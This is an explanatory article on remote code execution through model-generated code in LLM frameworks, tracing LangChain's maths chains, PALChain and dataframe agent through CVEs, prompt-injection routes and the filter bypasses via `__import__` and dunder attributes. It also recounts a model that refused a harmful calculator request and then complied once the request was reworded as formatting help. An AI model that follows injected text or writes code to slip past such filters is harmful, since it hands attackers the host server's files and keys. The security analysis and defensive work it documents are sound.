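# Remote code execution through model-generated code in LLM frameworks

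## Background: applications that run code written by a language model

Remote code execution (RCE) is an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. RCE vulnerabilities have appeared repeatedly in programs that ask a large language model (LLM) to write Python and then run the reply. An LLM is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, including program code on request. Many developers build LLM applications with frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which are libraries of ready-made components. Some of these components run the model's code automatically, so a flaw in one can expose every application that uses it. Anyone who can influence what the model writes may then be able to run code on the application's server.

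### Why developers let a model write code

The practice began as a way to avoid language models' arithmetic errors. In 2022 the standard way to have a model solve a word problem was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps in English before answering. Models often got the steps right but made mistakes in the arithmetic. In *PAL* (short for "program-aided language models"), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) instead had the model read the question and write a short Python program, which an ordinary Python interpreter ran to compute the answer. Their prompts showed the model a few sample questions, each with its program but without the final answer, since the interpreter would supply that.

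Using Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time, PAL solved 72.0% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, compared with 65.6% for chain of thought. The gap was far wider on a harder version, in which Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain of thought fell to 23.1% and PAL to 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases the researchers examined, the model's English reasoning was nearly the same for the small and large numbers, so the errors probably came from the calculation.

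Tables gave similar results. One task involves answering questions about a small table of penguins after a few are added or removed. Codex scored 79.2% on it with chain of thought and 93.3% with PAL. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, published the same month, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) applied much the same idea to financial reports, where a question draws on a table and the text around it. Their method raised Codex's score on the FinQA set from 40.4% to 64.5%, and they attribute the size of that gain mainly to avoiding mistakes with large numbers, such as those in the millions. They also explain that long calculations went so badly because a model that gets each addition right nine times in ten will get fifty in a row right less than 1% of the time.

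Models have since become very good at arithmetic without tools. In *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 of 220 long sums and products correctly, and its three errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The change is recent, though. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models, mostly from 2025, to add two random numbers of equal length and give only the sum. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and only the one with a code interpreter stayed accurate as the numbers grew.

 

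Applications originally ran model-generated code to do arithmetic, but models can now do most of the sums people usually ask about without it. Large tables still require code, because a file with a million rows will not fit into a prompt, so a program has to process it where it is stored.

An interpreter fixes only errors in calculation. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that it will still run an incorrect program. When Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on a second financial set, 47% came from wrong values in the variables and 33% from wrong logic. This matters for security too, because an interpreter will also run a harmful program. Chen and colleagues warned that generated code might, for instance, delete a directory, and they stopped the model's programs from importing any further modules. They wrote that this restriction worked reasonably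 well for maths questions but might get in the way of other tasks.

### One question, step by step

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical application in seven steps. Suppose a user wants to know how many seats are free in a hall with 38 rows of 24 seats after 117 people have sat down.

1. The user types the question into a web page, the front end.
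2. The front end passes it to the server, where the framework runs.
3. The framework inserts the question into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap in it that asks for Python code to solve the problem, and sends the result to the model.
4. The model returns text, which in this case is a short program.
5. The framework takes the program out of the reply and hands it to a Python interpreter.
6. The interpreter runs it, and the framework collects the output, 795.
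7. The front end shows 795 to the user.

The text in step 4 might look like this:

```python
seats = 38 * 24
seated = 117
print(seats - seated)
```

LangChain calls such a fixed sequence a chain. Two early examples are LLMMathChain and PALChain, which is named after the PAL paper.

Liu and colleagues point out that the user and the model never interact directly; the user's words reach the model inside the template. The model and the interpreter are also separated, and this separation matters more because the model only emits text, which ordinary framework code turns into action. Reiner (2024) writes in *Anatomy of an LLM RCE* that a text-producing machine can't be turned into something that runs code, so developers have to attach conventional software to run the code.

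Reiner's example is the calculator in LoLLMs, an open-source interface to various models. Its system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model in every session, lists a function named `calculate` and asks the model to write a block of structured text containing the function's name and a mathematical expression whenever it needs a calculation. Ordinary Python code then searches the model's reply for such a block, looks up the name in a list of available functions and calls the matching function. This code has the same kinds of bugs as other software. Reiner assumes that attackers can almost always get a model to ignore its restrictions, and so looks for the vulnerability in the connection between the model and the software around it.

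### eval, exec and the host process

Step 5 usually uses one of two Python functions. `eval` runs a string as a single expression and returns its value. `exec` runs a string as a whole program, which can span many lines.

```python
eval("2 + 3")                 # gives 5
exec("x = 2 + 3\nprint(x)")   # prints 5
eval("print('hello')")        # prints hello
```

The third line introduces the vulnerability. A developer may have put `eval` there to do arithmetic, but it also runs function calls, because they are expressions too. Security researchers call the point in a program where untrusted text does harm a sink. Here the sink is the call to `eval` or `exec`.

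A REPL (read-eval-print loop) is an interactive interpreter. A person types `2 + 3` at the Python prompt, sees 5, and types the next line. Frameworks offer models a REPL as a tool, a component that the model can request by name in its output. The sink can then be far from any code the application's developer wrote. Liu and colleagues traced one such path in LangChain. It starts at `create_csv_agent`, which a developer would call to let users ask questions about a spreadsheet file, and passes through several layers of the library to an `exec` inside LangChain's Python REPL tool.

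Where the code runs matters as much as which function runs it. The host process is the running application itself, with its files, its network access and its secret keys. Unless a developer has arranged otherwise, `exec` runs the string right there:

```python
orders = ["tea", "rice", "salt"]
exec("print(len(orders))")    # prints 3
```

The code in the string counted the items in a list from the surrounding program. It could have read a database password just as easily if the program had kept one in a variable.

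### From a question to an attack

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a harmless example. An application asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two catalogue numbers. A user enters a number followed by a request to ignore the earlier instructions and write a pirate-style poem about a parrot, and the chatbot includes the poem in its reply.

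In the indirect form, the text arrives in data that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a document. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch et al., 2023), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) revised in January 2025, gives a hypothetical example in which the seller of a mobile game uploads a 20-page datasheet to a gaming forum. In the middle, where few people will look, the seller has put an instruction to praise the game and its price. Teenagers who use a model to search the forum then get the game as a recommendation, although similar ones are free, and may never see the instruction. According to the guide, such cases arise from a basic property of LLMs, which process all input in the same way and do not separate instructions from other text.

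Model output can harm a server when an application passes it to an interpreter, which does not happen with the poem or the recommendation. The BSI guide gives the example of a maths application much like the one above. Users enter problems in everyday language, the model generates code to solve them, and the web application executes the code and returns the result. An attacker can instead submit an input that leads the model to generate code of the attacker's choosing, which the application also runs. Alt and colleagues suggest that such code might encrypt a connected database or send its contents to the attacker. They class the scenario as misuse of a model rather than an attack on one, because the model is still performing its original function of generating content.

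### How the flaw is numbered and classified

A CVE is the public identifier of one vulnerability in one product. For example, the flaw Reiner found in the LoLLMs calculator is CVE-2024-6982, and the project has fixed it. CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10, and six of the vulnerabilities Liu and colleagues found in frameworks scored 9.8.

The American non-profit MITRE maintains a catalogue that gives each kind of mistake a CWE number. The relevant entry here is CWE-94, "code injection", which predates LLMs. It covers any product that builds code from outside input without neutralising the parts that could change what the code does. The first real case it now lists is the maths component of an LLM framework, which turned user input into a Python expression and passed it to `exec`. CWE-95, a narrower entry beneath it, covers `eval` injection.

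MITRE has since added entries for AI. CWE-1427 covers how an application builds its prompts, and MITRE notes there that flaws could lead to RCE if the output goes to a code interpreter. CWE-1426 covers failure to validate a generative model's output, but MITRE directs analysts to CWE-94 when that output goes straight into a component that parses and executes code. One vulnerability can involve two entries in sequence. In one of MITRE's examples, prompt injection (CWE-1427) in a library for generating database queries led to arbitrary Python code execution (CWE-94). Under CWE-1426, MITRE also warns that developers may rely on input filters and the model's own training because they overestimate how well these work.

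The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks. The first example in its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* is model output that goes directly into a system shell or a function such as `exec` or `eval`. Because prompts can control what a model writes, OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to extra functions. It advises developers to treat the model like any other user and check its output.

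Improper output handling ranked fifth in OWASP's 2025 list. OWASP published a new list on August 4, 2026, and the entry fell to tenth and last, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection kept first place. The drop is weak evidence that the problem has faded, because OWASP's separate list for AI agents has an entry for unexpected code execution. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes that entry as covering unsafe code generation from crafted prompts.

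In classic SQL injection, an attacker types database syntax into a form and the application pastes it into a query. Here the attacker can write ordinary English and the model produces the code. MITRE therefore likens many of these cases to "second-order" SQL injection, where the hostile input reaches the vulnerable component indirectly. The classic fix of restricting input is hard to apply here. MITRE repairs a script that uses `eval` to read a list of numbers by accepting only whole numbers, but an application built to run generated programs cannot do that.

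## How injected text becomes running code

An attack follows the same route as the question about free seats. It has seven stages: entry of the hostile text, the prompt template, the model's reply, extraction of code from the reply, any filter, the sink and the result. The attack can fail at any stage up to the sink.

### What makes a framework function vulnerable

To search frameworks for this kind of flaw, Liu and colleagues first had to say exactly what they were looking for. They define a "vulnerable API", where an API is a function that a framework offers to application developers. Slightly simplified, the definition reads:

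```
∀A [ A(I) → ∃E ( E(C) ∧ ( C ∈ M(I) ∨ C ∈ I ) ) ]
```

A is the vulnerable API, I is the user's input, and M is the model, so M(I) is the model's reply to that input. C is code, and E is any function that can run code, such as `exec`. Whenever A receives a user's input, some function E runs code C that comes from either the model's reply or the input itself.

An attacker can exploit some flaws without using the model. Three of the 20 vulnerabilities Liu and colleagues found are triggered by something other than a prompt: two by a file that the application loads, and one by a request sent directly to the application's API.

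The formula has no term for filtering or isolation, so it identifies candidates without proving that any of them is exploitable. Auto-GPT, an early program for running models as agents, had two paths from a developer-facing function to code execution. Liu and colleagues counted neither as a vulnerability, because Auto-GPT ran the code in a container, separate from the host process. The formula also refers only to user input, so it covers text that a stranger has planted in a document only if "input" means everything the application reads.

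### A harmless program traced to exec

LangChain's `create_pandas_dataframe_agent` is one of the functions that fit the definition. A dataframe is a table held in memory by the Python library pandas, and an agent is a program that lets a model request tools repeatedly until it has an answer. The developer supplies a model and a dataframe, and users can then ask questions about the table. Suppose that one user, instead of asking a question, types a request to run these two lines:

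```python
word = "hello"
print(word)
```

The program is harmless, but it has nothing to do with the table, and a harmful one would take the same route.

In its current source code, LangChain raises an error before any text arrives unless the developer has turned on the `allow_dangerous_code` option. The code also includes a warning against using the agent with untrusted input. Once the option is on, LangChain creates a tool called `PythonAstREPLTool` and gives it the table under the name `df`.

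The attack begins when the user's text reaches the server. An application can stop it here by refusing free text, and Liu and colleagues found applications whose limits on prompts made injection impossible. Such limits also remove much of the reason to have a model answer questions.

A 2023 bug report by the GitHub user PyroGenesis, *extra_tools argument in create_pandas_dataframe_agent() doesn't seem to be working*, includes a printout of the whole prompt. The prompt starts with a statement that the model is working with a dataframe named `df`, a description of the Python tool and a format for replies. The first rows of the table follow, and the user's text comes last, after the label "Question:". LangChain inserts that text into the template unaltered.

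**Reply.** The model must now name the Python tool and write a program for it. LangChain's *Pandas Dataframe integration* shows a normal case with a list of the Titanic's passengers. When asked how many people had more than three siblings, the model wrote one line of pandas code under the label "Action Input" and got back 30. The attack works only if the model writes the two-line program in that same place. No code runs if the model refuses or answers only in words.

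**Extraction.** The agent reads the tool's name and the program out of the reply. Other frameworks mark the code differently. PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables, tells the model to put the code between start and end tags. Reiner found that LoLLMs, the interface with the calculator, skips any block of structured text it can't parse, so a badly formatted reply can make an attack fail. But a warning that the model writes around a well-formed block has no effect, because the extraction code ignores it.

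**Filter.** The tool passes the program through `sanitize_input`. In LangChain's published source code, this function only strips spaces, backticks and the word "python" from the start, and spaces and backticks from the end. Models often add these when they format code for display. Despite its name, the function does not check whether the code is safe, and `PythonAstREPLTool` has no other filter. Some frameworks do have filters that try to block unsafe code, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around them.

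**Sink.** The tool parses the program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a representation of its structure, so that it can separate the last statement from the rest. It runs the earlier statements with `exec` and the last with `eval`, which lets it return a value as an interactive prompt would. A miniature version looks like this:

```python
import ast
tree = ast.parse('word = "hello"\nprint(word)')
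names = {}
exec(ast.unparse(tree.body[0]), names)   # sets word
eval(ast.unparse(tree.body[1]), names)   # prints hello
```

A program with only one `print` call would therefore run in `eval`. If `eval` fails on the last statement, as it does with an assignment, the tool retries that statement with `exec`.

The tool starts the program with only one name defined, `df`, but this restricts little because Python automatically adds its builtins, the functions it makes available everywhere, to any namespace that lacks them. In an example from LangChain's documentation, the model was asked for the square root of the passengers' average age and first wrote code that failed because `math` was undefined. It then imported the `math` module, and its next attempt worked. The import persisted from one call to the next, so an attacker could also split a program across several calls.

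The tool captures "hello" and returns it to the model, which writes an answer for the user. By default the agent can repeat this loop up to 15 times, and error messages also go back to the model, as with `math`. A check on the final answer comes too late to prevent harm, because the program has already run. Hiding the output does make an attacker's work harder, as does a model's tendency to make up plausible output. Liu and colleagues found applications that seemed to have run code but had not.

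### Other ways in

Typing a prompt to the model is the best-documented way to run code through it. Liu and colleagues ran code on servers this way, as did Reiner, and in May 2026 Microsoft did the same to an agent built with its own framework, Semantic Kernel. A single prompt started the calculator program on the machine hosting the agent. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

The evidence for indirect injection is more mixed. It is well established that hidden instructions in retrieved documents can redirect a model. Such instructions can sit in web pages, emails and code repositories, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The security firm Gray Swan has run tests with instructions meant to cause harms including data theft and the compromise of a whole system. These tests cover how a document affects a model's behaviour, but they don't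 follow the text into an `exec` call inside one of the frameworks discussed here.

Another tool's output can carry instructions in the same way. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an experiment by Pedro and colleagues on a chatbot connected to a database of job postings. An attacker adds a record containing text that is made to look like an answer and tells the model there are no postings. When another user asks what jobs are available, the chatbot reads the record and can report that there are none. The experiment changed the chatbot's answer but did not run any code.

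Injecting instructions through a table cell or column name has only been shown to be possible in principle. LangChain's dataframe agent includes the table's column names and first five rows in the prompt by default, so anyone who can edit those parts of a spreadsheet can add text to the prompt. In the newer version of the agent, which LangChain recommends, the rows go into the system message. Models learn to give that message priority over what users type, so it is a poor place for text from an untrusted file. A developer can turn the preview off, but the model still sees any cell that its own code prints. Liu and colleagues attacked this agent through typed prompts, so their results don't show how well an instruction in a cell would work.

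### The template and the model as barriers

Some frameworks turned out to be harder to attack than LangChain because they surround the user's question with other text, though their developers had not planned this as a defense. With LangChain, a plain request to execute some code was enough. PandasAI wraps each question in a longer text with the date, the table's size and first rows, and instructions about the form of the answer. The template for LlamaIndex's `PandasQueryEngine` similarly puts the table's first rows and a set of instructions before the user's query.

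According to Liu and colleagues, an attacker's request is always much shorter than these templates and looks out of place inside them. The model often failed to write the requested code. The researchers suggest that the surrounding text dilutes the request and draws the model's attention elsewhere, or that safety training leads the model to refuse. They didn't run an experiment to separate the two causes, so dilution is a plausible but unmeasured explanation.

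A prompt could trigger 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities on their list. In 11 of these, special wording got the prompt past the template or the model's training, and the other six needed no such wording. PandasAI also had a filter, so an attacker had to get past both the template and the filter. An attempt that evaded only the filter got the table printed back, and one that overrode only the template got no response. An attempt that did both ran a command on the server.

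A model can refuse a harmful request repeatedly and then comply when it is reworded. When Reiner asked the LoLLMs calculator to evaluate a harmful expression, GPT-4o did not call the function. Reiner then asked for the finished block of structured text directly, and the model refused again. The third request presented the task as routine help with formatting, and the model wrote the block, which LoLLMs ran.

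The extraction stage explains why that worked. The model judged the purpose of the conversation and apparently treated the block as text to tidy up, not a calculation to perform. The LoLLMs server acted only on the string and could not distinguish an example from a request. Refusal training helps only when the model recognises what the string will do once it leaves the conversation, and the model often has little information about that.

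This barrier also changes whenever a developer changes the model. Reiner notes that the wording of an attack has to suit the model in use. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried to make a test application send web requests of an attacker's choosing, and the results varied substantially across seven models. A team that replaces a large commercial model with a small one on its own hardware may lose most of the protection without changing the code that runs programs. Microsoft advises against counting the model as a security boundary and recommends treating every tool parameter it can influence as though an attacker had written it.

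### How often current models resist

Models have become much harder to hijack since Reiner's test in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report published with the model, gives results from an automated attacker. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so its failure rate was about an eighteenth of Sol's. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

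The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, failed in all 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Gray Swan's benchmark is more useful for judging the risk from a persistent attacker, because it measures how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. It uses attacks collected in a public competition.

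| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

The two companies may have used different sets of attacks, so comparing models from the same company is more reliable than comparing models from different companies. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this benchmark.

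Even if each attempt rarely succeeds, repeated attempts can make at least one success likely. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, that chance would be 19% after 100 attempts and 88% after 1,000.

Real attempts are not independent, and older measurements show that the formula can overestimate an attacker's success. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on that model worked 4.7% of the time. The formula would then predict 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Probably some scenarios are easy to attack and others are resistant to nearly every attack, so repeated attempts on the resistant ones gain little. The success rate still rose more than thirteenfold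 from one attempt to 100.

Attackers gain more from retrying when they can query the application directly. Someone typing into a public web page can reword the request after each failure with little effort, and one success may be enough to take over the server. The developer can respond by limiting the number of queries or blocking users whose requests keep failing. An attacker who has planted text in a document usually has to wait for somebody to open it and may never learn why the attack failed.

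How often injection succeeds also depends on the model's environment, so a figure from one kind of application may not hold for another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

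These figures are also hard to apply to applications that run generated code, because the tests of direct injection measure whether a user can make a model disobey its developer. In LangChain's dataframe agent, the developer uses the prompt template to instruct the model to answer users by running Python. A user who asks for a short Python program is overriding very little, and the two lines that print "hello" would give a well-behaved model no obvious reason to refuse. The remaining safeguard is the model's judgement about whether a particular program looks harmful, which a 99.99% rate of resistance to direct injection doesn't measure.

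## LangChain's LLMMathChain and PALChain, and the fixes that were bypassed

LangChain's two early maths chains, LLMMathChain and PALChain, originally ran whatever program the model returned. LangChain changed both after security reports. It replaced Python in LLMMathChain with a small language for mathematical expressions, which removed most of the danger. PALChain has to run whole programs, so LangChain added a filter, but researchers found two ways to bypass it within six months.

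### LLMMathChain

LLMMathChain took a question in English, asked the model for Python and ran the reply. The example in LangChain's *LLM Math* asks for 13 raised to the power of .3432, and the model answers with two lines:

```python
import math
print(math.pow(13, .3432))
```

LLMMathChain passed the model's code to LangChain's Python REPL, which ran it with `exec` and returned the result. Nothing limited the code to mathematics, so the chain would run any program a user persuaded the model to write. The flaw became public as CVE-2023-29374 on April 5, 2023, with a CVSS score of 9.8. It affects every LangChain release up to 0.0.131.

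One contributor proposed an early patch that replaced `exec` with `eval`. The change stopped some of the attacks in the original bug report, but `eval` still runs function calls, and one call is enough to start another program on the server. Other LangChain developers pointed out that the patch was incomplete. The firm Include Security later reviewed this history and considered the patch almost as bad as the original problem, according to Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*.

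LangChain then stopped passing the model's text to the Python REPL and instead used numexpr, a Python library that evaluates mathematical expressions. The model now had to write an expression such as `13 ** .3432`, without `import` or `print`. In a note on the change, which appears with LangChain's *Agent Benchmarking*, the developer explained that a calculator should permit only mathematical expressions. The chain got the same score as before on a limited set of maths problems. The developer added that more permissive tools, such as the REPL itself, would need other protection, perhaps a combination of a filter, a restricted form of Python and a container with few privileges.

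Public records of this fix are inconsistent. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the company's database of vulnerable packages, still listed no solution in May 2026. Safety, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, reports that LangChain 0.0.142 includes a fix, and it links to the numexpr change. Safety is probably right, because later advisories describe LLMMathChain as using numexpr.

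### eval inside the maths libraries

The new design still contained an `eval`, now inside numexpr. The library has to convert text such as `x * 3` into a form that it can calculate quickly, and it leaves the parsing to Python. It gives `eval` the text along with special objects in place of the variables, and these objects record each operation instead of performing it. A miniature version looks like this:

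```python
class Recorder:
    def __mul__(self, other):
        return f"multiply by {other}"

eval("x * 3", {"x": Recorder()})   # gives 'multiply by 3'
```

Numexpr works well for ordinary arithmetic, but it did not check the text before evaluating it, so an expression could include Python unrelated to mathematics. LangChain had removed its own call to `exec` but was now sending the model's output to another function that could run it as code.

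GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (September 1, 2023) describes the result as arbitrary code execution and again gives a score of 9.8. It lists LangChain 0.0.245, which was released after the switch to numexpr. The flaw affects numexpr versions before 2.8.5, and LangChain released its own patch in 0.0.308. Because numexpr is an optional dependency of LangChain, a developer has to check the installed version of each package separately.

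numexpr's developers fixed the flaw by searching the text for forbidden characters before evaluating it. According to Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631*, the forbidden items include semicolons, colons, opening square brackets and double underscores. Ordinary arithmetic rarely needs any of these. Python needs a colon to define a small function inside an expression and a square bracket to pick an item out of a list. Double underscores mark dunder attributes, such as `__class__`, which expose the language's internals. The filter is still a blocklist, but it has an easier job than a filter on whole programs, because it can reject a great deal of Python without getting in a calculator's way.

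Five weeks after that CVE appeared, LangChain added a third maths chain with the same weakness. LLMSymbolicMathChain handles symbolic mathematics, in which an answer can contain letters as well as numbers. LangChain says it borrows heavily from LLMMathChain and uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The chain passes the model's text to SymPy's `sympify` function, which uses `eval` to turn a string into a mathematical object.

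That flaw is CVE-2024-46946. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates it to September 19, 2024 and scores it 9.8. The affected versions are listed as 0.1.17 through 0.3.0 of `langchain_experimental`, a separate package for LangChain's research code. The lower limit looks wrong. GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) dates the chain's introduction to October 5, 2023, and the release list in OSV's *GHSA-v8vj-cv27-hjv8* (2024), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, shows the package still at 0.0.51 in February 2024. Releases before 0.1.17 that include the chain are probably vulnerable too.

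### PALChain and its first filter

PALChain applied the program-writing method of Gao and colleagues. One of its standard examples asks how many pets three people have in total. Cindy has four, Marcia has two more than Cindy, and Jan has three times as many as Marcia. The model writes a function along these lines:

```python
def solution():
    cindy_pets = 4
    marcia_pets = cindy_pets + 2
    jan_pets = marcia_pets * 3
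    return cindy_pets + marcia_pets + jan_pets
```

LangChain adds a line that prints the function's result, here 28, then runs the whole text. numexpr can't replace Python in this chain because it evaluates single expressions and can't define functions or assign variables.

*Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain*, a developer's blog post from July 10, 2023, describes the attack in the bug report behind the first PALChain CVEs. The attack needed only a one-sentence prompt. It asked the model to import a module, use it to run a shell command that lists files, and then add one and one, and PALChain ran the command.

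Four CVEs appear to cover the same flaw in PALChain: CVE-2023-36258, CVE-2023-36188, CVE-2023-36095 and CVE-2023-38896. A count of CVEs therefore overstates the number of separate mistakes in the chain. The records list different LangChain releases, such as 0.0.64 in INCIBE's *CVE-2023-36188* (2023) and 0.0.194 in OSV's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023). The OSV record also identifies two functions that set up the chain, `from_math_prompt` and `from_colored_object_prompt`. Vulners' *PRION:CVE-2023-38896* lists the same two functions and links to the same bug report as the records of CVE-2023-36258 and CVE-2023-36095.

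LangChain's fix was to parse the program into an AST and inspect it before running it. If the `allow_imports` setting is off, the filter rejects any program that contains an import statement. If `allow_command_exec` is off, the filter checks the name of every called function against a blocklist, which originally contained `system`, `exec`, `execfile` and `eval`. LangChain's current source code leaves both settings off by default and also rejects a maths program that doesn't define a function named `solution`.

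The core of the check on function calls fits in a few lines:

```python
import ast
code = "def solution():\n    return sum([4, 6, 18])"
for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(code)):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
        print(node.func.id)   # prints sum
```

This program passes because `sum` is not on the blocklist. If a program calls `eval` by name, LangChain raises an error without running it.

LangChain also added a time limit, ten seconds by default in the current code. It stops programs that would loop forever, but code can read a secret key in far less time. The July blog post, written while the filter was still a proposal, calls the filter a good first step that would make attacks much harder without closing the vulnerability. It recommends keeping users' input away from such chains until developers can run the generated code in a proper sandbox, an environment that limits what the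 code can reach.

The records disagree about which release fixed the first flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) gives 0.0.247, while *PT-2023-25499* (2023), a record of the same CVE from the security company Positive Technologies, gives 0.0.236. The two numbers probably refer to different fixes. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) and Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-36188 langchain* (2023) both list 0.0.236 as the fixed version, which suggests that LangChain added the filter in that release. According to Safety, LangChain moved PALChain from its main package to `langchain_experimental` in 0.0.247.

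Upgrading to 0.0.247 protected an application by removing PALChain. A developer who still wanted PALChain had to install the experimental package, where it still relied on the filter. Include Security found a similar problem with LangChain's dataframe agent. Vulnerability databases listed the agent as fixed, but its code had also moved to the experimental package.

### The __import__ bypass

On August 29, 2023, LangChain added a security notice to PALChain. Gruevski (2023), in *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, wrote that restricting Python safely is known to be hard and that LangChain's mitigations could not replace a sandbox. The sandbox would have to be outside the Python process that runs LangChain, so users were responsible for setting it up. According to the notice, the AST inspection would not deter sophisticated attackers.

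Three days later, on September 1, researchers at Palo Alto Networks reported a way around the inspection. Python's import statement has an equivalent among the builtins, a function named `__import__` that takes the module's name as a string. The two forms do much the same thing but produce different nodes in the AST:

```python
import ast
type(ast.parse("import math").body[0])                # ast.Import
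type(ast.parse("__import__('math')").body[0].value)   # ast.Call
```

The import check covered only import statements, and the check for dangerous function calls did not include `__import__` among its four blocked names. Palo Alto Networks used this gap to load Python's `subprocess` module, which can start other programs, and ran a command on the machine. Blocking `system` did not prevent this, because `subprocess` can run the same commands through functions with other names.

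LangChain put a warning on the package's download page the next day, and the bypass received the identifier CVE-2023-44467 on October 9. The patch extended the blocklist. Miggo's *CVE-2023-44467* identifies `__import__` as the addition, and a copy of the code from June 2024 lists only the original four names and `__import__`. The patch blocked the reported bypass, but the filter still checked only import statements and the names of called functions.

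The published version numbers for this flaw conflict. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) lists LangChain before 0.0.306 as affected and `langchain_experimental` up to 0.0.14 as vulnerable. That range implies that the next experimental release contained the patch, yet the entry offers no solution. Palo Alto Networks gives 0.0.306 as a version of `langchain_experimental`, which can't be right, because according to OSV that package had not passed 0.0.51 by early 2024. The company also says the four-name blocklist applied "until version 0.3.5", which conflicts with the advisories.

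Official advice was also confused. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's July 24 alert, *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain Gen AI* (2024), covered this flaw and an unrelated one, and listed LangChain versions before 0.0.317 as affected by both. An administrator who upgraded only the main package could have left an old copy of `langchain_experimental` in place. Researchers had also bypassed the patch for CVE-2023-44467 by the time the alert appeared.

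### The dunder attribute bypass

CVE-2024-27444, from February 26, 2024, is a bypass of the `__import__` patch. It relies on dunder attributes, which connect every Python value to the rest of the language. A harmless example starts from the number 3:

```python
(3).__class__.__base__         # gives object, the root of all classes
len(object.__subclasses__())   # counts classes built directly on it
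```

The first line contains no function call, so a check on calls has nothing to inspect. The second line calls `len` and `__subclasses__`, but neither name was on the blocklist. A program can use the list of classes to reach functions in modules that Python has already loaded, and through them the builtins, without an import statement or a direct call to `__import__`.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) lists eight attributes that the filter did not block, including `__subclasses__`, `__globals__` and `__builtins__`. The flaw affects `langchain_experimental` before 0.0.52 and has a severity score of 9.8. LangChain patched it by adding a second blocklist, for attributes, which applies to every attribute a program uses, even outside function calls.

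According to its entry in LangChain's *Commit Graph*, the patch blocks "some ways" to trigger code execution in PALChain. LangChain has since further extended its lists of forbidden functions and attributes. The current source code has six functions and nine attributes on these lists. Among the newer names are `__code__` and `compile`, which was still missing in June 2024.

Neither of the longer lists includes the builtin function `open`, which reads and writes files, so PALChain's filter does not stop a generated program from opening any file that the host process can read and returning its contents as the answer to a maths question. Adding `open` would help with that case, but the filter would still permit every other function that its developers had not thought to forbid.

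### An opt-in step

LangChain's next security change, Yurtsev's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* (June 2024), added the `allow_dangerous_code` setting and left the filter unchanged. Developers must turn the setting on to use PALChain, the dataframe agent or similar agents with a REPL. Yurtsev's stated aim was to make it obvious that these components rely on a Python REPL.

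The missing opt-in is tracked separately as CVE-2024-38459. GitLab's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024) describes how `langchain_experimental` before 0.0.61 provides access to a Python REPL without an opt-in step, and attributes the flaw to the incomplete fix for CVE-2024-27444. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024) scores it 7.8, lower than the 9.8 of the other flaws.

The setting prevents a developer from using PALChain without realising that it runs generated code, but once the setting is on, an attacker faces the same filter as before. Around the same time, LangChain removed the REPL from another of its packages. Yurtsev wrote in *Remove Python REPL from community* that the REPL was behaving as expected and posed no actual security risk, and that the removal was meant to satisfy security policies that merely look for `exec` in the code.

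### The CVEs in order

The dates below are those on which each CVE became public. "Experimental" stands for `langchain_experimental`.

| Date | CVE | Affected versions | Patch | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 5, 2023 | CVE-2023-29374 (LLMMathChain) | LangChain through 0.0.131 | numexpr replaced `exec` | numexpr used `eval` on unchecked text |
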